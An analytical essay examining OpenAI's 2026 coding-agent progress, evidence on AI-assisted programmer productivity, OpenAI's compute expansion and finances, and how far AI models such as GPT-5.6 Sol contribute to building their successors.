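Altman said in July that Codex had started far behind Claude Code. Greg Brockman had explained why that spring in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI always had the best results in programming competitions, he said, but its models had never been exposed to a real company's codebase, which is much messier than a competition problem. OpenAI began working seriously on this problem around the middle of 2025. A team listed how real work differs from competitions, then collected data and built training environments where the model could practise software engineering, including being interrupted "in weird ways".

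The Codex team had faced the same problem earlier. According to Sequoia Capital, OpenAI's o3 model was already excellent at competitive programming, but it needed extensive further training to learn professional habits such as matching a project's style, writing thorough tests and describing its changes properly.

On 6 February 2026 Altman discussed OpenAI's new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in TBPN's *Sam Altman Breaks Down Codex 5.3, Responds to Anthropic’s Attack Ads* (2026). In mid-March Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications, told employees to pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and other productive uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). On 24 March OpenAI announced it would close Sora, which had gone viral after its launch the previous September. The app was due to close on 26 April and the service for outside developers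 on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

Sora was using a lot of compute when every leading AI company was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Brockman also gave a technical reason, that Sora's models were on a different "branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, so work on one did little for the other. He said OpenAI didn't have enough compute even for its two highest priorities, a personal assistant and an agent that solves hard problems. The closure freed mainly chips for coding, because the Sora researchers stayed on world simulation, now for robotics, according to a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026).

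Altman's remark that Sora "would have been super successful" is doubtful. Axios counted it among OpenAI's unprofitable products and called it "popular-for-a-hot-second", so OpenAI may have given up less by closing it than he suggested. But the decision shows how much OpenAI wanted to catch up in coding. In the spring Brockman said "we are caught up", although he admitted that Codex was still weaker at designing user interfaces. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, after a limited preview in June.

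### The scores of 9 July

OpenAI published these results with GPT-5.6, alongside those of its previous model and two of Anthropic's:

| Test | What it asks of the agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | A combined score for writing features, using a terminal and working in real codebases | 80 | 76.4 | 77.2 | 72.5 |
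| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Finish a job by typing commands, which takes planning, repeated attempts and several tools | 88.8% | 85.6% | 83.1% | 78.9% |
| DeepSWE | Complete long engineering tasks in real codebases | 72.7% | 67% | 69.7% | 59% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Read a codebase and a description of a problem, then write a change that passes the tests | 64.6% | 59.4% | 80% | 69.2% |

Sol led narrowly on the first three. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) shows how much such scores depend on the harness. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 78.9% on Terminal-Bench in OpenAI's figures but 82.7% with a harness that Anthropic used. That difference is larger than Sol's lead over Fable 5 on the Coding Agent Index. Sol's advantage in efficiency is clearer. OpenAI reported that Sol took less than half as long as Fable 5 on the index, used less than half as many output tokens and cost about a third less.

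On SWE-Bench Pro, Sol scored more than 15 points below Fable 5 and also trailed the older Opus 4.8. The independent developer Simon Willison noticed that, just before the launch, OpenAI had published an audit estimating that about 30% of the test's tasks are broken. The timing was convenient for OpenAI, but the estimate may still be right.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, Fable 5 must have passed at least a third of those to score 80%. It could have passed all the broken tasks and only 50 of every 70 sound ones, while Sol passed none of the broken tasks and nearly 65 of every 70 sound ones. Sol would then be the better programmer. That is an extreme case, and both models took the same test, so broken tasks alone don't explain why one did so much better. The audit makes Fable 5's lead hard to interpret but doesn't show that it is false.

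### The best programmers and the two-week-old startup

Altman said that most of the best programmers he knows now use Codex. This may well be true, but he is OpenAI's chief executive, and the programmers he knows are not a random sample. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites an early 2026 survey by the Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter, which found that Claude Code was the most popular AI tool among the developers who answered. In February METR put Claude Code's share of all commits (recorded sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, at about 4%. Both findings are from before GPT-5.6, so they don't refute what Altman said in July.

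A coding agent's popularity also depends on whether employers pay for it. Shortly after April, Microsoft told most of its engineers that they would lose access to Claude Code and should switch to Copilot CLI, a similar tool from its subsidiary GitHub.

The evidence about quality doesn't clearly favour Codex either. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that projects were more likely to merge Claude's pull requests than Codex's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Willison, who had early access to Sol, found it very competent but had not found it better than Fable 5 at complex coding. Overall, the evidence fits Brockman's "caught up" better than the idea that Codex had pulled ahead.

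Altman's example of the two-week-old startup implies a speed-up of at least 26 times, since he thought the same product would once have taken a year or more. Demirer and colleagues found an increase close to that only in the amount of code. They combined public data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers with records of their AI use, and matched each person who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted autocomplete and both kinds of agent produced about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits, but only 1.3 times as many releases (finished versions for people to use).

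A startup with no customers and no old code can skip much of the work that slows others down, so two weeks for a first version is believable. But people may not want the product. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces and found that the number of new apps rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience.

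Codex's public code gives an idea of what is normal among heavy users. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated how much work the code's 41 collaborators did each day. The share of working days on which one person did at least 24 hours' worth, or three ordinary days' work, rose from 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026. Such days were still uncommon even in this group, and Epoch AI says the rise falls short of causal evidence.

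### The position in late 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. MindStudio reported that it scored 57.9% on Terminal Bench 4.0, a much harder version of the command-line test, compared with 37.3% for Sol and 55.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Reviewers at Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens on practical tasks. They concluded that Astra belonged to a new class of models that are fully capable AI engineers.

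Astra scored more than 20 points higher than Sol, which was only about two months older, but just two points higher than Fable 5.1, so OpenAI and Anthropic were still close. Hands-on use can't show how much faster such an agent makes people work, because that requires a comparison with people working without it.

### Are experienced programmers faster?

METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) reports that the developers had forecast AI would make them 20–24% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The tools have changed so much that this result is out of date, but the trial still shows that programmers can misjudge their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

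Starting in August 2025, METR tried again with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had taken part before, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, they took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. But METR warned in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) that these estimates were unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thought the true speed-up was probably larger.

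Murphy-Hill and colleagues avoided this problem by observing Microsoft's engineers without assigning them to groups. The researchers studied engineers who used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the second week of January 2026. They used the records of colleagues who never used either tool to predict how many pull requests these adopters would have merged without them. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date in the previous October and found no significant effect, as expected if the method is sound.

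The gain showed no clear sign of fading by the end of April, and it came on top of any benefit from the older AI tools Microsoft's engineers already had. But the adopters chose to use the agents, and may have had other reasons to be more productive that winter. Merged pull requests also range from trivial to large. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation.

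A larger randomised trial has taken place, but its results have not been published yet. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees of an Indian IT company to no AI, a weaker AI model or a choice of models that included stronger ones. They had seven hours to complete 14 programming tasks, which hidden tests then graded. The company took away everyone's usual AI tools in advance, so employees who liked working with AI could not refuse to work without it. The results should show what AI adds on unfamiliar code, though programmers who know a project well, like those in METR's first trial, may benefit less.

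People's estimates of the benefit are higher. In a survey METR published in May, technical workers estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed the literature in November and found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes. They concluded that AI assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

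In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 companies that adopted AI at different times. Agents made people more productive at coding, but reviews took longer and needed more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back for revision. As a result, only part of the coding gain reached the companies' software output.

Demirer and colleagues explain the same pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between the two is 0.25, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If both count equally, the standard formula for the output *Y* from an amount of code *X* and human effort *H* is

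*Y* = (½*X*^−3 + ½*H*^−3)^(−1/3)

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Infinite code would raise it by only 26%, because people still have to check it. The equal weights are an illustration, but any weights give a ceiling. The ceiling rises only if AI also takes over some of the checking, or if people have less to check.

### From better code to better models

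Progress in coding shows that AI companies can train agents to do long, useful jobs when a computer can check the result. AI research includes many such jobs, so agents make good research assistants. OpenAI's researchers already use them heavily, and the agents very likely speed up some of the work.

Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks the amount of code alone supports a stronger conclusion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa applied several standard economic models to this figure, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. This was his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. He also assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. The gap between 17 times as many lines and 1.3 times as many releases is a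 reason to doubt that assumption, although Anthropic's engineers are not typical GitHub users.

Even if Kwa is right, doubling researchers' output is self-improvement in Good's sense only if the resulting models speed up the research again. The history of Codex doesn't show this happening. According to Brockman, Codex caught up because people noticed what their models lacked, built training environments to supply it, and took compute away from other products. AI may have written much of the code, but we can't tell that from a rising score on Terminal-Bench.

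## The growth of computing power and who pays for it

OpenAI closed Sora because it didn't have enough chips for both Sora and Codex. Altman wants to fix the shortage by buying far more of them, and his reasoning is a fuller version of the "flywheel" in *The Gentle Singularity*:

1. More chips, and the electricity to run them, let OpenAI train larger models, try more research ideas at once and run more agents.
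2. The results are better models and better products.
3. Better products bring in more revenue, and they make investors willing to put in more money.
4. OpenAI spends the money on more chips and electricity.

Tokenfeed (2026) summarised an OpenAI post from April in nearly the same terms.

In the first step, extra chips are used mostly for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for inference and half for research, including training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was also doubling roughly every month by October.

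The first and third steps need the same chips. A chip that is running a model for paying customers can't be used to test a new training method at the same time, so a company short of chips has to choose between earning money now and improving its next model.

### Why OpenAI was short of chips

Altman told Morse that OpenAI had "badly undershot" on compute because the financial markets had shaken his confidence. He had faced pressure over spending in late 2025, when Brad Gerstner, a podcaster and OpenAI investor, asked him how a company with $13 billion in revenue could make $1.4 trillion of spending commitments. "If you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer," Altman replied, according to Futurism's *Do You Know Who I Am?*. By February 2026 OpenAI was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on compute through 2030, a source told Reuters, whose report The Manila Times published as *OpenAI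 expects compute spend of around $600 billion through 2030* (2026). The two totals are consistent with Altman's account, but they may cover different years, so they don't prove that he cut his plans by more than half.

On 22 July, three days before the podcast came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that the target was rising again, with a new projection of about $750 billion through 2030. According to the part of the story reproduced by OODA Loop (2026), the increase came from new agreements with cloud companies, and the spending had caused tension between Altman and his finance chief, Sarah Friar. Altman's admission that he had bought too little computing power was therefore also an argument in an ongoing dispute inside OpenAI.

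Other evidence suggests that the shortage was real. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion this year and still not meet demand. The hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen by about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), though a given chip should get cheaper as better ones come out. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively this year, which is a little odd, since a company that can't serve all its customers has little reason to attract more. It was probably more worried about losing customers to Anthropic.

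When Morse asked about bottlenecks, Altman put transistors first and electricity second. He had been less clear about the order in October 2025. The notes to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) call energy "the binding constraint to chip-building". That same month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he listed electricity, buildings, power equipment, chip factories and paying customers, and said OpenAI needed them "all at once".

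OpenAI can't get around the chip limit by changing suppliers, because Taiwan's TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and its rival AMD. Altman told Stratechery that he would like TSMC "to just build more capacity". Whether chips or electricity is the tighter limit may depend on the year, since chips are scarce now and some of the electricity OpenAI has contracted for won't be available until 2028 or later.

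### What OpenAI has contracted for and what it runs

Companies usually measure the size of data centres in gigawatts (GW) of electrical power. Headlines use the same unit for capacity that is announced, contracted, under construction or already running, and for OpenAI these amounts are very different.

OpenAI's computing ran on about 0.2 GW of electricity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. Its computing power grew faster than its electricity use because newer chips do more with each watt. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold in those two years, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, to 1.7 million. OpenAI owns very little of this hardware and rents most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

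The 1.9 GW figure was seven months old when Altman spoke, and Epoch AI's September estimates include nothing more recent. Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI to have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026.

OpenAI launched its Stargate project in January 2025 as a $500 billion venture with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and promised to secure 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States by 2029. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which OpenAI published in April, announced that the company had already passed this goal. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) explains that OpenAI was counting capacity under signed contracts. In July, then, OpenAI had contracts for more than five times the power it had been using at the start of the year. Bloomberg also notes that Stargate has become a brand for all of OpenAI's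 data-centre plans, so the name no longer indicates who is building a site or paying for it.

One of the sites under construction is in New Mexico, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that the site will hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, about three times the total computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

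On the same day as the $750 billion projection, OpenAI announced a data centre in Georgia, the first for which it is the lead developer. 李 reports in *云支出目标狂飙至7500亿美元！OpenAI豪掷超300亿美元建数据中心，推出Presence平台进军企业软件市场* that OpenAI has signed a contract with Georgia Power for 3.2 GW. The first few hundred megawatts should arrive in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. OpenAI puts the full cost at over $30 billion and is looking for partners. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt, compared with $50 billion per gigawatt in the original Stargate plan, so it probably excludes most of the chips. 李 also reports that OpenAI had recently scaled back other plans, leaving some projects in Britain and Norway and pausing the expansion of its main Texas site.

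OpenAI has signed at least two more large deals since the podcast:

- **Ohio.** In August it took a 20-year lease on a campus that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia*, gives the size as 10 GW, with Nvidia backing the finance for the first 5 GW. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, gives 8 GW and 4.25 GW, perhaps counting only the power that reaches the computers. On either count, Nvidia's guarantee covers only about half the campus.
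- **AMD chips.** In November the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years, as Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*, reported.

OpenAI's spending projection may have been higher in July than the public knew. In *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, Stan (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had given investors a projection of $856 billion in a July presentation. The gap between that figure and $750 billion may come from different definitions of compute.

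OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI points out that 12 GW by the end of that year would mean growth of about 2.5 times a year, still very fast but slower than the tripling of 2024 and 2025.

### Doubling every nine months

OpenAI used perhaps 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so its growth could be unusual. For the world as a whole, Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The doubling time *T*, in years, for something that grows *r*-fold a year is

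*T* = ln 2 / ln *r*

For *r* = 2.5, the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.916 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. For *r* = 6, it is under five months. Sales of computing power therefore take about twice as long to double as they did in 2023.

This is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks, because 2023 was exceptional. ChatGPT had just come out, Nvidia had a much better chip to sell, and demand for it was very high. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

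Capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, doubling about every five and a half months, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI attributes the difference largely to newer chips, which run agents more efficiently, and expects the pace to slow. If agents can replace researchers, agent capacity may be the most important number, because it limits how many agents can work at once. But it measures how much agent work the chips could do, not how useful that work is.

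Fast growth of this kind does not run away by itself. If each unit of compute pays for the same fraction of a new unit every year, the amount of compute *C* follows the rule for compound interest:

d*C*/d*t* = *gC*

Here *g* is constant, so every doubling takes the same time. For a runaway, *g* must rise as *C* rises. In the simplest case *g* is proportional to *C*, which gives d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first took nine months, the next would take four and a half, then two and a quarter, and *C* would become infinite after 18 months. With a constant doubling time of nine months, *C* would quadruple in that period.

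No real quantity becomes infinite, but a loop that reinforced itself in this stronger sense should make doubling times shorter for a while. The doubling time for chip sales has become longer since 2023. Altman's four steps could therefore all be working as he describes and still produce only ordinary exponential growth.

OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, growing faster than the world's total, and it can't keep growing at that rate for long. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. If the world's total grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to mid-2026, they would reach that share in a little over three years.

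After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require total investment to more than double every year, even with better chips. Just doubling each year from Epoch AI's starting point of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030 and $128 trillion in 2034, about as much as the whole world now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. But it doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because constant investment would still add chips for years and companies could keep improving their models with the chips they have.

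### Does the loop pay for itself?

Stratechery's interviewer asked Altman in October 2025 who would pay for about a trillion dollars of deals. "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it," he said, but he added that OpenAI would help its suppliers find financing before that revenue arrives.

OpenAI showed investors its third-quarter results on 10 November 2026. The first two rows below come from 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of reports by Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal, and the other two are calculated from them.

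| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs | about $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Share of costs that revenue covered | 40% | 48% |

OpenAI's revenue grew by almost half in three months and covered a larger share of its costs. But costs rose by about $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so the loss widened. The adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which warns that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

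OpenAI spends more on compute alone than it earns. Greg Brockman testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. Its revenue for the year would be about $36 billion if the first quarter matched the second and the fourth quarter matches the late-September rate of about $50 billion a year.

Investors and lenders therefore have to cover the rest. OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and has raised the first $11 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). That is about equal to its adjusted loss for one quarter. OpenAI has postponed its public share sale until 2027. In July, it told investors to expect a total cash burn of $278 billion. If this covers the same years as the $856 billion for compute, OpenAI expects a shortfall of about a third of its compute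 bill.

### A real loop or a forecast?

There is good reason to think investors are funding a loop that already works. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* credits the rebound to demand for OpenAI's newer models and enterprise products, which is the step in the loop from better models to more revenue. OpenAI's business revenue doubled in one quarter and is now about half of its total. Anthropic is further along. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, by Epoch AI's estimate, and reported revenue of about $17 billion. Anthropic's revenue looks slightly higher relative to OpenAI's because it includes sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of those sales. Even so, a frontier AI company can evidently earn more than it spends on compute.

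OpenAI's losses also don't prove that its models lose money. A company could spend $1 billion on a model that earns $2 billion the next year, but lose $1 billion that year because it spends $3 billion on the next model. If the second model then earns $6 billion while the company spends $9 billion on a third, the loss grows to $3 billion. Each model earns twice what it cost, but the company's losses triple because it spends three times as much on each new model. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing about threefold a year, so it could be in this position. We can't tell from its total revenue and losses, because they mix the earnings of old models with the cost of new ones.

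The example works only if the next model also sells, and OpenAI has made its commitments on the assumption that the next several will. If its projected $750–856 billion in compute spending starts with the $50 billion for 2026, the remaining four years will cost an average of $175–200 billion each. Annualised revenue would have to grow about fourfold from its September level of roughly $50 billion just to cover the compute.

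The $50 billion figure itself caused an argument. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that it was $20 billion lower than the figure OpenAI had given investors a month earlier, and that people took the drop as a sign of a weak business.

Some of the money also returns to the companies that invest it. In January OpenAI invested $500 million in SB Energy and leased 1.2 GW of data-centre capacity from it, and SB Energy agreed to become a major OpenAI customer (OpenAI, 2026). Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, is backing the finance for the Ohio campus and will be its only chip supplier. In February Nvidia was also close to investing $30 billion in OpenAI, which pays to use its chips. These deals aren't improper, and SB Energy's subscriptions can't account for much of $10 billion in quarterly revenue. But when a supplier funds its customer's purchases,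 those purchases are poor evidence of independent demand.

The largest cloud companies have so far paid for much of the construction from their own profits. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then have to use savings, borrow or sell shares, and the pace of building would depend more on the confidence of lenders and shareholders.

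On balance, investors are relying on a forecast, although it is better founded than most. Customers already pay for about half of what OpenAI spends, a large share for a company growing this fast. But the leases and contracts make sense only if those customers pay several times as much within four years. A strong quarter makes that more believable but doesn't show that it will happen. If it does, it will support the gradual reading of Altman's claim, because this loop doesn't depend on AI doing the research.

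### Does AI speed up the building?

In *The Merge*, Altman imagined running AI on more computing power until it worked out how to build better chips. A modest version of this has happened. On 25 August 2026, a month after the podcast, OpenAI published results for its own inference chip. *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* reported that the chip does more work per kilowatt than competing chips, and that OpenAI had used AI in the design. A chip like this eases the electricity shortage a little, since the same power station can support more agents. Jalapeño is an early example of what Forethought calls the chip-technology loop.

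Production is harder to speed up because it needs factories. There is little sign that AI has shortened the time it takes to build factories, power stations or data centres. 李 reports that OpenAI expects to build data centres faster and more cheaply, but that Sachin Katti, who runs its compute strategy, attributed this to what its staff had learned from building two or three generations of them.

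Some delays are political. Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers* (2026) reported in July that New York had enacted the country's first statewide moratorium on data centres. Coding agents can do little about the moratorium or about Georgia Power's timetable, which runs to 2032.

If AI begins to speed up chip production, Epoch AI's estimates should eventually show sales of computing power doubling in less than nine months. It would still be hard to be sure of the cause, because the arrival of Rubin or a rush of new investment could have the same effect.

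## What AI contributes to research inside OpenAI

More chips can make AI better even if people do all the research, so judging whether AI is helping to improve itself requires evidence about how the research is done. Most of that evidence comes from OpenAI, which decides what to publish. By the time Altman spoke on 25 July, OpenAI had made public a claim about one model's part in its own creation, some figures on how much its staff used agents, and an account of one model training another. More detailed figures came out in September and November.

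### "Instrumental in creating itself"

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself" and explains that the Codex team used early, unfinished versions of it to debug its training, manage its deployment and interpret its test results. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the model created itself.

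During the training run, researchers used Codex to look for faults, track changes in the model's behaviour and propose fixes. It also built applications that showed them how the new model differed from older ones. Engineers used it to find bugs in the harness, and at launch it helped them add chips when traffic surged.

In the example most like research, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did in each turn. The model devised simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions and users' positive and negative replies, ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report. Choosing how to measure this took a small amount of scientific judgement, but a person had asked the question, and the model was reporting on its own performance.

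Some headlines reduced this to "Codex built itself". Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called that an overstatement, because other software companies were using AI for similar jobs. The criticism is fair, although quick debugging matters more to OpenAI than to most companies because a fault in a training run can hold up thousands of chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the launch, stated that the model did not reach the High threshold in AI self-improvement. At that level, OpenAI's safety rules call for added safeguards against a model's ability to speed up AI research.

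OpenAI gave no estimate of the time saved, but wrote that many of its researchers and engineers described their jobs as fundamentally different from two months before. They can't have been typical, because, as Willison pointed out, a chart that OpenAI published in September shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents was close to zero through February. Probably only a minority of enthusiasts had changed how they worked.

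### Agent use before the podcast

By spring, Greg Brockman was saying that AI wrote about 80% of OpenAI's code. The Next Web warned in *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) that the evidence on productivity is much more contested than this figure suggests. If a programmer specifies a function in detail, lets an agent write it and then corrects its mistakes, AI has written most of the code but may have saved little time.

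OpenAI has also counted the output tokens that Codex and ChatGPT produced for its employees. According to *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, the median researcher generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* puts the increase for research at 56-fold, compared with 32-fold for customer support, 27-fold for engineering and 13-fold for the legal department.

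A 32-fold increase in customer support's tokens does not mean that it became 32 times as productive. A chatbot answers once, while an agent produces text at every step of its loop, so moving a job from ChatGPT to Codex can multiply the tokens without any more work getting done. This also affects Codex's share of the total. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported that 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens came from Codex, but an employee could ask ChatGPT questions all day and still get nearly all their tokens from one long Codex job.

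When OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July, it said the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference (running coding models for its own staff) had grown 100-fold over the previous six months. It said its use of agent tokens had grown about 22-fold over the same period.

The 100-fold increase in the agents' share of research compute mostly reflects how little they used in January. A share can't exceed 100%, so theirs must have started at 1% or less. If it was 10% in July, for example, it had been 0.1% in January.

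The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If they cover the same work, and total research compute didn't shrink, each token in July took at least four and a half times as much compute as in January. Researchers may have switched to larger models or given their agents far more to read. Or the token figure may include sales, finance and other departments that OpenAI mentions in the same passage.

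OpenAI acknowledged that adoption figures "do not measure research progress on their own", but the figures are evidence that its managers valued the agents. The managers gave agents a much larger share of research compute even though OpenAI was so short of chips that it had closed Sora. That shortage gave them a strong reason not to waste chips, though they could still have misjudged the benefit, as the programmers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed.

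During internal testing of GPT-5.6, the average active researcher's daily output tokens rose to more than twice the peak under GPT-5.5, and pull requests and experiments per researcher also increased, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*.

### Sol post-trains Luna

The case in that title was the most dramatic evidence available when Altman spoke. Luna is the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models. After its first training, a researcher used Codex to give Sol, the largest, a prompt that OpenAI called "fairly under-specified". The researcher told Sol to find the right training configurations, choose suitable chips, start the training script and check that everything was running properly. At the launch presentation, an OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might have done this job in the past, and that it now felt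 as if "the automated researcher is pretty close".

Two days later Jason Liu, who works at OpenAI, explained that the job was smaller than this suggested. Most of Luna's training configuration already existed, because OpenAI had used it to post-train Sol. A training configuration sets things such as which practice tasks the model attempts, how far each result shifts its weights and how many chips share the work. Sol had to adapt the existing configuration to a smaller model and run the training. Liu thought this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers "maybe an extra two weeks", and he still considered it "a huge deal".

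OpenAI had largely solved the harder problem, deciding which skills to train and how to reward them, before Sol received the prompt. Sol then did a long and responsible job, but it was an assistant's job. The first account alone could easily give the impression that Sol worked out how to train Luna.

If both researchers had worked full time, the job would have taken them a combined 20 working days, or 160 hours. That is long by the usual standard, since METR considers its own measurements unreliable for tasks above 16 hours. But the researchers may have spent some of the two weeks waiting for training runs, and one success doesn't show how often Sol would succeed. Four days before the podcast, METR (2026) had warned that reports of AI's contributions to AI research are biased towards successes and hard to compare with human effort. OpenAI would probably not have shown the Luna run at a launch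 if it had failed. Although Liu's estimate is one employee's guess at how long people would have taken, it does give a size for the contribution.

It is also unclear whether Sol did the job better or worse than people would have. To find out, OpenAI would have needed people to post-train another version of Luna from the same starting point.

Sol helped to make a model weaker than itself, whereas the machine in Good's argument designs a better one. Luna scored 74.6 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index, to Sol's 80. Luna could still help the next model indirectly, because it costs a fifth as much per token as Sol and OpenAI's researchers could use it for easier jobs. If Luna's post-training overlapped with other work on the GPT-5.6 launch, saving two weeks on it may not have brought anything forward.

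### Sol improves the software that runs it

Four days after the podcast came out, OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reported that Sol had made itself cheaper to run. Altman probably knew this when he spoke, but most of his listeners could not have.

One improvement was to the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out a model's mathematical operations on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI. A GPU can often calculate faster than it can fetch numbers from memory, so a badly written kernel leaves it idle. Suppose the model has to multiply two large tables of numbers and then add a constant to every result. If each operation has its own kernel, the GPU writes the results of the multiplication to memory, then reads them back to add the constant. A single combined kernel adds the constant before the results leave the chip, which gives the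 same answer with much less waiting.

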